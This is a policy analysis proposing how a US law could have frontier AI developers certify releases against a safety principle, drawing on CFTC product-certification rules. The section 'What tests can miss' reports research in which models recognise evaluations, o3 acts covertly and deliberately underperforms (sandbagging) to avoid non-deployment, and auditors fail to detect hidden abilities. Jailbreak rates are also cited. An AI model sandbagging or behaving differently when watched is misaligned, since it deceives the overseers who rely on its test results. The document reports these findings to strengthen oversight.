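The 2024 Senate bill comes closest to a self-certification and objection-window regime because it combines a required filing, a deadline for the office and a power to object to that particular release. To match the CFTC's rule procedure, it would also need a certification by the developer, a temporary stay and an explicit rule for what happens if the office misses its deadline. Because the office could have prohibited a release, the bill is also closer to an approval system than the CFTC's treatment of new products is.

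Among current proposals, OpenAI's blueprint has the procedure closest to a self-certification and objection-window regime. It includes a compulsory review, a deadline and a default in favor of release. It has no certification, and OpenAI deliberately left out any power to object. Adding even a short stay on release would change the blueprint's main bargain, in which developers accept scrutiny and keep the final decision.

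Anthropic's framework includes certification and a range of powers but no objection window, and its certificate covers a company's conduct over a year. Warner's bill and the executive order both provide for early access, which is voluntary under the order. Neither ties that access to a decision on whether the release can go ahead.

The FRONTIER Act may need the fewest changes to its text. If Congress required the release report a fixed number of days in advance, the Secretary would have time to read it and could stop the launch with an emergency order, which the bill already allows. Developers would still not certify compliance, and the bill has no equivalent of the CFTC's power to pause a rule simply because it is novel or poorly explained. A reviewer who found that the report lacked detail but saw no sign of imminent catastrophe would have to allow the release.

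Congress has little time left to make such changes. Its current term ends on January 3, 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

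## Deciding what an AI developer would have to certify

When an exchange lists a new contract, it certifies that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act. No American AI law yet contains a safety standard that a developer could certify a release against in the same way, so whoever drafts the regime has to define what developers must certify as well as how they certify it. A developer could certify that it followed its own safety framework, that the model stayed below a danger threshold on named tests, or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

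| Claim | Who could disprove it | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework | Employees, auditors, or an agency with access to company records | Compare the framework's promises with what the company did | The company writes the framework |
| The model passed named tests | Anyone with the model and the tests | Run the tests again | A true result may reveal little about the danger |
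| The remaining risk is acceptable | Mostly insiders | Show that the company didn't believe it, or left out contrary evidence | It is partly a forecast and partly a value judgment |

Company records can mostly settle whether a developer followed its framework, such as whether it ran a test the framework promised before release. Outsiders can sometimes check too, if the framework defines its thresholds concretely. OpenAI gives its top cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, said its own results supported the rating.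 If OpenAI had certified a lower rating, AISI's results would have been good evidence against that certification, though OpenAI could still have disputed the meaning of "many" and "hardened".

The larger problem is that a developer can meet its commitments by weakening them. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would require annual outside audits, but Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in a June 2026 critique that the auditors would test compliance with the developer's own framework, not whether its published report was complete or its redactions were justified. She suggests that the developer also file an unredacted version confidentially. A certificate should at least state which version of the framework applied and list any changes since the last release.

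Test results are the easiest claim to check. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results, with 95 percent confidence intervals, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. A rerun can settle a dispute only if the reviewer uses the same model version, tools, spending limit and number of attempts, so the certificate has to state them. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails all ten attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

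A claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder to disprove because it is partly a prediction, like an exchange's claim about manipulation. Disproving it would require evidence of what the company knew when it signed, such as an internal memo with a much higher risk estimate than the certificate's.

A workable certificate could still include all three claims if the developer stated as fact that it followed its framework and reported its test results accurately, and gave its view of the remaining risk as an opinion, with reasons.

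### How the CFTC turns a principle into evidence

The CFTC also asks exchanges to certify a forecast. Under Core Principle 3, in the eCFR, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Guidance in Appendix C to Part 38 of the agency's regulations explains how to estimate this susceptibility in a way that staff can check.

If a contract settles by delivery, the exchange has to estimate the deliverable supply, because a trader who buys most of it can control the price. Under the 2012 text of Appendix C on govinfo, the estimate should cover at least three years, month by month where the data allow, and include the season when supplies are lowest. The exchange should state its assumptions and document its sources well enough for CFTC staff to replicate the estimate. It should also exclude goods already committed under long-term agreements, unless it can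 show that they regularly reach the open market. For example, if approved warehouses hold 100,000 tonnes of copper and 40,000 are excluded for this reason, the exchange should count only 60,000.

If a contract settles in cash, the exchange must show that the settlement price is reliable, publicly available and timely. Event contracts need different evidence. In March 2026 CFTC staff asked exchanges to explain how each event contract settles, name its data sources and assess its resistance to manipulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Staff also signaled that exchanges should avoid contracts on a single player's statistics because one person can easily manipulate the outcome, according to Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC issues new guidance for prediction markets* (2026).

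Markets Media's *CFTC advises on self certification of event contract series* reports that a second CFTC staff letter told exchanges not to file broad templates, because staff cannot tell from them whether the exchange has analyzed each contract it intends to list. Unchained's *CFTC warns exchanges against template style self certifications for event contracts* dates the letter July 24. One certificate for a whole family of AI models would raise the same doubt about whether the developer had analyzed each model.

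The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* also allows an exchange to describe only the parts of the market that bear on the new terms if a closely related contract is already trading. This is another precedent for lighter filings on minor AI updates. A separate CFTC regulation requires an exchange to believe that everything it tells the agency is accurate and complete, and to omit nothing material. An AI statute needs this duty at least as much, because a developer can mislead a reviewer even when every test result it reports is true.

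The CFTC can write guidance like this because it knows how a trader corners a market and which quantity limits the attempt. Among AI risks, cyberattacks probably come closest to this, since testers can see whether a model has broken into a system. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A drafter should therefore start with cyber capability.

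### A draft principle for cyber capability

A principle modeled on the CFTC's could read:

> A developer may release a frontier model only if the model, with the safeguards and access limits in force at release, does not readily enable a serious cyberattack that its user could not otherwise carry out.

Accompanying guidance could ask for five things:

1. A description of the release, including the exact model version, who can use it, which tools it can operate, and whether the developer will publish the weights.
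2. Test results with the safeguards switched off. For each test, the developer gives the date of its design, the number of attempts and successes, the time and money allowed, and the target's defenses.
3. Test results with the safeguards on, including every bypass that testers found and whether it still works.
4. Known gaps, such as tests that the developer skipped or cut short, signs that the model recognized a test, and objections from staff or outside testers that remain unresolved.
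5. The signature of a named executive with the authority to stop the release, and a separate signature from the head of testing for the results.

The executive could sign a statement along these lines: "After reasonable inquiry, I believe that this filing is accurate and complete, that it omits nothing material, and that the model meets the principle."

Published results for GPT-6 Astra show why the second item needs so much detail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100 percent on individual tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra averaged only 52 percent, about the same as Sol. Irregular added that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)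 reports that the same model broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every completed run. Both findings can be correct because the targets differed, but a developer that quoted only Irregular's statement about hardened targets would have given the reviewer the wrong impression.

The certificate should also report how well a model's safeguards hold up when a tester keeps trying. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not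 independent and OpenAI makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes regression tests, which check whether jailbreaks from earlier testing still fail. A reviewer could easily repeat these tests, but they don't cover jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

For an open-weight release, the third item would count for little because users can remove the safeguards, so the reviewer would have to judge the model mainly on its results without them. The principle would therefore be much stricter for open weights without needing a separate rule.

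### Safety cases

The developer also has to explain why all this evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks.

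A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and explains why the evidence supports each. A developer might argue that its model adds little to cybercrime because beginners cannot get past its refusals and experts can already do what it does. If a reviewer finds a jailbreak that beginners can use, half the argument fails and the conclusion clearly no longer follows. A general assurance of safety is much harder to test this way.

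Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. In their account, an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to be written after the model is finished and to rest on the developer's failure to find a problem. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The result can be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

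The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has gone further, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. He has a point, because a company that has to argue for a conclusion may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who helped bring safety cases to AI, suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case" against the release. Feakins and colleagues object that bodies such as the British Ministry of Defence have examined risk cases and rejected them. The list of known gaps in the draft above is a more modest way to show reviewers the unfavorable evidence.

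*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes tools to help developers write safety cases, check them and store the validated versions. The stored versions might be the most useful part for enforcement. If a certificate later looked false, investigators could see what the developer had argued when it signed.

### What tests can miss

A test measures what a model can do only if the model performs as well as it can, and it may not do so if it recognizes the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a reviewer should assume that a current model can often tell when it is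 being tested.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters most when the test measures behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to stop acting covertly against its instructions. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, so the real reduction may be smaller. A developer that certified only the 0.4 percent figure would omit this reason to doubt it.

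Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment from the same project, o3 read that its developers would not deploy a model that did too well in chemistry, and it deliberately got some questions wrong. This matters more for a cyber certificate, because a low score would make the model look safer than it is.

Sandbagging is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train several models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Prompting the models to try harder did not always reveal the hidden abilities. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task did bring out its full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

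That side effect makes the training a poor lie detector, but it matters little for a certificate, which should report the most the model can do. The guidance could therefore require the developer to train a copy of the model on each type of dangerous task before testing it. This would add cost, and the developer would need secure facilities for tasks such as weapons design.

### How quickly a fixed test ages

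In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, known as cyber ranges. According to Constantin, the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

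The results came out on December 1:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One model had seemed unable to beat the range, but the next did so easily. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real companies might be harder to attack, though many are surely less well protected than Zero Energy.

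If a statute passed in the summer of 2026 had required developers to certify that a model could not complete Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified. Both Astra models and every comparable model after them would not have. Officials would then have had to block all those releases or ignore the test, and in either case the test would no longer have helped them distinguish between new models.

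Shorter tests are losing value too. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were outpacing hacking benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. Updating a test with new material can evidently restore some of its value, at least for a while.

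### Broad principles or fixed tests

The best argument for fixed tests is fairness. A developer knows in advance what it has to do, a small company faces the same standard as a large one, and a hostile official can't invent a new objection after the filing. A false report of a test result is also much easier to prove than a false opinion about risk.

Broad principles last longer. The ban on readily manipulable contracts has applied to contracts on wheat, bitcoin and elections without Congress rewriting it for each. A principle also covers dangers that no test measures, and a developer can't satisfy it by training a model to do well on a known list of questions. But broad principles are vague, and the CFTC's long struggle with thin explanations suggests that firms will use that vagueness to write as little as they can.

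Khan raises a practical problem with putting tests into binding rules. An agency that revises such rules normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, which can easily take longer than Zero Energy lasted. The better division is probably to put the principle in the statute and the tests in guidance, as the CFTC does with deliverable supply. A developer could use other evidence if it explained why that evidence was at least as good. (The companies under review would have opinions about which tests belong in the guidance, so the agency should publish their suggestions.)

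Each test should also have an expiry date. Six months seems reasonable for cyber tests, or less if a model solves the test in every run. Retired tests would still have some use in showing a model's minimum capability. If a model completes Zero Energy, for example, the reviewer knows it is at least that capable and can concentrate on the safeguards.

### When the certificate is false

California's SB 1047 shows how certification can go wrong politically. The version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties if it determined, before training, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify the basis for this conclusion under penalty of perjury. A good-faith error would not count against a developer that reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until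 it met the other requirements.

The bill required companies to swear, under penalty of perjury, to the abilities of a model they had not yet built. Critics in the technology industry complained that developers could go to prison for misjudging their models, which overstated the danger because perjury requires a knowing falsehood. In August 2024 lawmakers replaced the perjury provisions with civil penalties. The final bill required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people would use them.

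A civil penalty may catch more false certificates than a criminal one. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, as the FRONTIER Act mostly would, a developer has a reason to avoid tests that might embarrass it. The CFTC's standard also covers falsehoods an exchange reasonably should have known about. Under that rule, a developer that skipped an obvious test could not plead ignorance. Criminal penalties could remain for executives who lie.

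The developer's opinion about remaining risk needs its own rule. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about securities filings, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. An AI statute could adopt the same approach, so that a developer would not be liable for an honest misjudgment but would be liable if it hid a failed test or a written warning from its own staff.

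Fines have to be large enough to deter false certifications. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, and much less for the leading companies. A penalty based on the revenue from the certified model would grow with the incentive to lie.

Most of the evidence would be inside the company, so enforcement would depend heavily on employees. California's SB 53 already protects some AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report "severe risks" or "safety failures". Khan warns that neither phrase is precise enough for a court to decide a retaliation case. A certificate would make the protection easier to draft, because the law could cover anyone, including a contractor or outside tester, who gives the reviewer evidence that a filing is false or omits something material.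 An engineer who saw a model fail a test would then need only to compare the result with the filing. The law could also offer whistleblowers a share of the fine, as the CFTC does for tips that lead to large penalties.

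## Setting the review period and staffing the reviewer

A reviewer would need weeks to check a certificate that includes full test results, known gaps and an opinion on the remaining risk. A statute can fix the length of the review period, but the number of reviewers depends on the yearly budget. The CFTC has lost about a quarter of its staff since 2024, while the number of listed contracts has more than doubled and the deadlines for exchange filings have stayed the same.

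### The CFTC's staff and filings

The CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports that the agency had about 708 full-time equivalent staff in September 2024 and 556 a year later. Digital Today, citing a press report, says the number had fallen to 535 by February 2026. Despite the smaller staff, Congress kept the agency's appropriation at $365 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount that the CFTC's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) shows for fiscal 2025.

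The CFTC wants $410 million and 650 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2027, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026). The agency describes this as 14 more people, but reaching 650 from the February payroll would mean adding 115. The chairman, Michael Selig, told House members that the budget would leave the agency "adequately staffed" and called reports of a shortage "fake news", according to FedScoop.

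No public count of the agency's product reviewers appears to exist, so it is hard to say who is right. The CFTC's estimate of its workload before the boom in event contracts was 848 product filings and 1,412 rule filings a year, or about nine every business day. It also estimates that an exchange spends 22 hours preparing each product filing.

There is no comparable figure for 2026. *The facts speak* (2026), an article by the head of FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that the number of listed contracts rose 167 percent between 2024 and April 2026. If product filings had grown at the same rate, exchanges would now make about 2,260 a year. That is probably too high, because one filing can cover many event contracts. But staff also have to examine each new exchange, and the number of exchanges rose from 18 to 23 in a year, with another 13 applications pending.

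The cuts may matter even more after listing. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked the GAO to investigate them. Her letter cites a count of 58 CFTC enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 11 in the first 12 months of the new administration. Staffing is only one possible reason for the drop, since the agency also says it is ending "regulation by enforcement". Whatever the reason, a one-day wait before listing is much harder to defend if the agency brings few cases afterwards.

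Congress has also given the CFTC new work without enough money to do it. Aitan Goelman, a former CFTC enforcement director, told Bloomberg Government (*CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets*) that the budget "really didn't keep pace" when the agency took on swaps in 2010. An AI statute could easily repeat this mistake by creating a review duty in one bill and leaving the funding to another.

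### One filing for several related contracts

The CFTC has tried to save time on paperwork. Since June 2, 2026, exchanges have been able to submit one set of supporting documents when certifying several closely related contracts, instead of uploading identical copies for each (Markets Media, *CFTC Streamlines Product Self-Certification Process*, 2026). Selig said the change would reduce unnecessary burdens on both the exchanges and the agency.

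For example, an exchange that lists temperature contracts for 20 cities, all settled by the same weather service, can explain its method once. Reviewers can then focus on differences between the cities, such as whether someone could tamper with the thermometer in one of them.

But a shared document also makes it easier for an exchange to leave out those differences. Each additional contract takes less work to list, so exchanges may list more of them, and the reviewer still has to think about each one. The CFTC's July warning against broad templates suggests it saw this danger. If reviewers spend most of their time on analysis rather than opening files, combined filings will save them less time than they save the exchanges.

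A developer that releases large, medium and small versions of a model could reasonably file one description of how it trained and tested them. It should still report separate test results for each version and list the differences in safeguards and access. Otherwise the reviewer might learn a lot about the large model but almost nothing about the small one.

### What CAISI can afford

CAISI has far less money than the CFTC. Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, and considers that too little to assess models systematically. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the whole budget would pay for 50 people. The number of testers must be lower, because CAISI also writes standards and pays for computing.

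Before choosing a deadline, Congress should ask CAISI how many people can test a frontier model, how many models they tested in the past year, and how many working days each test took. These figures would be more useful than the total budget.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have raised CAISI's funding to about $100 million a year. Sexton treats that as a minimum. According to Khan, the main constraint at that funding level would be the cost of experts and classified computing. Ordinary computing is comparatively cheap because an evaluation runs a finished model rather than training a new one.

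AISI's tests on the Zero Energy network support her point about ordinary computing. At the median cost of $429 a run, the 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $4,700, which is less than one employee's pay for a week under the assumption above.

Those tests also give some idea of how long a review has to take. The median GPT-6 Astra run lasted 42.6 hours, so 11 runs would take about 20 days in sequence or about two days in parallel. But the network took five months to prepare, so a reviewer with a 30-day window can use only tests that are ready when the filing arrives, and it needs a separate team to build the next ones. The window should also leave time to repeat a test in case of setup errors like the one in Zero Energy.

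CAISI could share some of this work with the British institute, as it did when the two tested Kimi K3. Classified tests would be harder to share. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI access to classified computers that can run frontier models, whether they belong to CAISI, another agency or a commercial provider. Khan points out that CAISI's staff would also need security clearances, and that agencies outside the Commerce Department would need a way to send it their data. She says these arrangements do not exist in usable form. Clearances take time, so CAISI could not quickly hire extra testers for a busy month.

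Pay is another problem. OpenAI suggests hiring powers like those Congress gave the government's semiconductor program, but Khan notes that these would speed up hiring without closing the gap between government and industry salaries.

### How many reviewers

The average number of reviews open at once is the number of filings a year multiplied by the days each review lasts, divided by 365. Suppose developers make 30 filings a year, the window is 30 calendar days, and each review occupies eight people throughout. The team might include two people testing cyber capabilities, two testing biological and chemical capabilities, two trying to break the safeguards, an engineer, and a team leader. On average, about 2.5 reviews would be open at once, which would need about 20 people.

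If every substantial update required a filing and the total number of filings reached 150, about 12.3 reviews would be open at once, and the reviewer would need about 99 people.

The lower figure looks realistic for major releases. In 2026 OpenAI had at least four separately numbered models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. At OpenAI's pace, they would make 20 filings a year, plus any for smaller versions, published weights or weakened safeguards. To reach 150, each would have to file every 12 days, which is plausible only if the law requires filings for routine updates.

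Staffing for the average would leave the reviewer short for much of the year. The table assumes that the 30 filings arrive at random.

| Reviewers | Full reviews they can run at once | Share of the year with more open reviews than that |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2, with four people spare | 45% |
| 24 | 3 | 24% |
| 32 | 4 | 10% |
| 40 | 5 | 4% |

If four developers filed within the same fortnight, all four reviews would be open together for at least 16 days and would need 32 people. If filings were random, there would be a 54 percent chance of four or more in at least one of the year's 26 fortnights. The real chance is probably higher because developers watch each other's launches. If all four filed on the same day, a staff of 20 could assign only five people to each model, and the full reviews would take 48 days.

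Forty reviewers would cost $12 million a year at $300,000 each, or four-fifths of CAISI's present budget. With 150 filings, the reviewer would need about 144 people to limit staff shortages to roughly 5 percent of the year, which would cost $43 million. A budget of $100 million would cover that and leave money for computing and building tests. But if scarce experts cost $600,000 each, 144 people would cost $86 million.

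These totals leave out holidays, training and work on models already on sale, which can be urgent. Sexton writes that the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came after another company discovered a jailbreak and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. A reviewer with no spare staff would have to pull people off open reviews to investigate a report like that.

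### How long the window should be

The drafter should decide how much review work each model needs before choosing the window. Eight people working for 30 days provide 240 person-days of review. With the same eight people per model, a 15-day window would require only ten reviewers on average, but it would halve the review of each model to 120 person-days.

A longer window reduces the number of reviewers needed when several companies file at once. If each review still took 240 person-days, about 22 people could handle four same-day filings in a 45-day window, compared with 32 in a 30-day window. That would save about $3 million a year. But the longer window could add 15 days to each of 30 releases, or 450 days in total, so the government would save less than $7,000 per day of delay. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law takes in about $1.4 million a day. If each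 day of delay cost it even one percent of that, or about $14,000, hiring the extra reviewers would be cheaper overall.

Thirty days seems a sensible starting point for reviewing a major release, with enough staff to run four or five reviews at once. Ten business days, the CFTC's review period for exchange rules, could be enough to rerun a developer's tests on a modest update, but it would leave little time to look for new jailbreaks, question the developer and test again.

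The statute should also say when the 30-day review period starts. The reviewer could have three business days to reject a filing that lacks a required item or working access to the model. If it didn't reject the filing in that time, the review period would run from the original filing date. This would stop an overloaded agency from hiding its backlog by leaving filings unaccepted, a weakness of the EPA's system for new chemicals.

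### Reducing the workload

There are ways to avoid missed deadlines besides hiring, and each changes both the risk of delay and the risk of overlooking something dangerous.

| Remedy | Effect on delay | Effect on missed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for re-filing | Minor updates don't wait | A dangerous change may fall below the threshold |
| Triage | Simple cases finish sooner | A quick screen may misjudge a model |
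| Contact before filing | Less work remains after filing | More time for testing, but the developer may change the model |
| Fees | Shorter if they pay for reviewers | Lower if the reviewer can spend the money |
| Outside assessors | Shorter in busy periods | Depends on their skill and independence |
| One extension | Up to 20 more days in busy periods | Fewer releases without a full review |

A threshold for re-filing would reduce staffing needs the most, because it accounts for the difference between 20 reviewers and 99. OpenAI's blueprint leaves the details to Congress. The rules could require a new filing if the developer publishes the weights, weakens the safeguards, gives the model powerful new tools, or finds that its score on a dangerous-capability test has risen by more than a set amount. For smaller changes, the developer would send a short notice and release the update immediately.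 If reviewers spent two person-days on each of 120 such notices, they would spend 240 person-days in total, the same as on one full review.

Developers could still get around a threshold by making a large change in small steps. Five updates that each raise a score by 8 percent would raise it by 47 percent in total, yet none would cross a 10 percent threshold on its own. The law should therefore apply the threshold to the total change since the last full review, not to the change since the previous update.

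Triage means giving more attention to the filings that seem most dangerous. The CFTC already does a simple form of this. According to the CFTC, exchanges send 99 percent of their filings through an online portal that routes them to the right staff and helps the agency spot high-impact ones. A body reviewing frontier models could assign 12 people to each of the ten riskiest filings in a year and three to each of the other 20. It would then need an average of 15 reviewers instead of 20, and the riskiest models would get 50 percent more attention. But the first screen would rely mostly on the developer's own results. Assigning the full 12 people to two randomly chosen low-risk filings might reveal whether the screen works, and would raise the average only to about 16.

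Early contact with the developer spreads out the reviewer's work. Even two weeks with a nearly finished version, about half the time the executive order's voluntary framework allows, would let testers fix setup problems. The developer might keep training the model after sharing that version, so it should list every later change in its filing, and the reviewer should repeat a sample of the tests on the final version.

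*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would add to the model testers a dedicated team that has more permanent contact with each developer and examines its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. With five developers, 20 examiners would allow four per company. They would already know the previous model and its weak points when a new filing arrived, which should save time at the start of a review.

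### Who pays, and who does the testing

The CFTC has asked to fund itself through transaction fees, but Congress has rejected the idea under several administrations. Senator John Boozman, who chairs the Agriculture Committee, opposes the fees because they would make hedging more expensive for farmers and energy users, according to Roll Call. FIA supports a larger CFTC budget but calls the fees a tax on hedging.

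Neither objection applies well to a handful of large AI developers. The $12 million for 40 reviewers would come to $400,000 for each of 30 filings. But a fee per filing would give developers a reason to describe a new release as a minor update. A yearly fee linked to AI revenue would avoid this, and small developers would pay less than large ones.

Collecting fees doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can spend them. The CFTC Office of Inspector General reports that under the CLARITY Act, a pending bill on digital assets, the CFTC could charge new fees only as Congress authorized in advance through appropriations, and that this power would expire after four fiscal years. If AI fees came with the same terms, the reviewer would still depend on the annual budget. Congress could instead let the reviewer keep and spend the fees under a fixed cap.

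Outside assessors could take some of the work. ARI argues that the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as the number of developers, updates and risks grows. Its plan has three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The government and one accredited private assessor, chosen by the developer, both examine each area of risk.
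3. Two private assessors do so, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

The government would conduct some of the examinations in every phase so it could still check the private assessors' work. An area would move to private assessors only after the government certified that enough were available.

Khan doubts that the country needs private assessors yet. She argues that governments use them when officials have too much work to do themselves, and that with about five developers, a government team could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. The staffing numbers mostly support her view, since 40 reviewers is a small office by federal standards, though 144 would be much harder to recruit.

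Private assessors would also hire from the same small group of experts as CAISI and the developers, and Sexton expects them to have more trouble getting classified information. Developers would usually pay them, which would require separate rules on conflicts of interest. For these reasons, ARI's order seems right. The government would do the first reviews and add private assessors only if it received more filings than its staff could review.

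### If the reviewer misses the deadline

Even a well-funded reviewer will sometimes run out of time. Khan objects that OpenAI's default in favor of release makes the review weakest when the agency is overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

The CFTC's procedure for approving products is a partial model. The agency normally has 45 days to review a request for approval. Under the 2024 revision, it can take up to 45 more if the submission is incomplete or the exchange doesn't fully answer questions on time. An AI statute should likewise extend the window when a developer delays access or an answer, adding one day for each day of delay. It also needs to extend the window for delays that are the reviewer's fault, because the model may still be largely untested even if the developer did everything right.

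One extension of 20 days would be about right. In the worst case above, with four filings on the same day and only 20 reviewers, the full work would take 48 days, and the extended window would last 50. But an agency with 50 days available may start using all of them, so it should have to give written reasons for each extension and publish how many it uses each year. If it needed one for more than a fifth of its reviews, Congress could reasonably conclude that it had too few staff or the wrong threshold for filing.

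The law could also require the reviewer to test open-weight models first, because nobody can recall them after release. Suppose one of the four filings in the worst case is for an open-weight model. The reviewer could put eight people on that model and four on each of the others. It would finish the open-weight review by day 30 and the other three by day 48, without hiring anyone.

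## Writing the power to stop a release

In June 2026 federal officials held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. They are useful to anyone drafting such a law because nobody had settled in advance what would justify a restriction, who could order it or how it would end.

### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

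At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two share an underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and was open to the public. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

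Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export license. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block semiconductor sales to China. The regulation it cited this time concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

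Answering a prompt probably doesn't count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never receive the model's weights, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train a copycat model on enough of the answers, a technique called distillation. But the same rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it.

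Commerce lifted the restriction in stages. On June 26 it let selected partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

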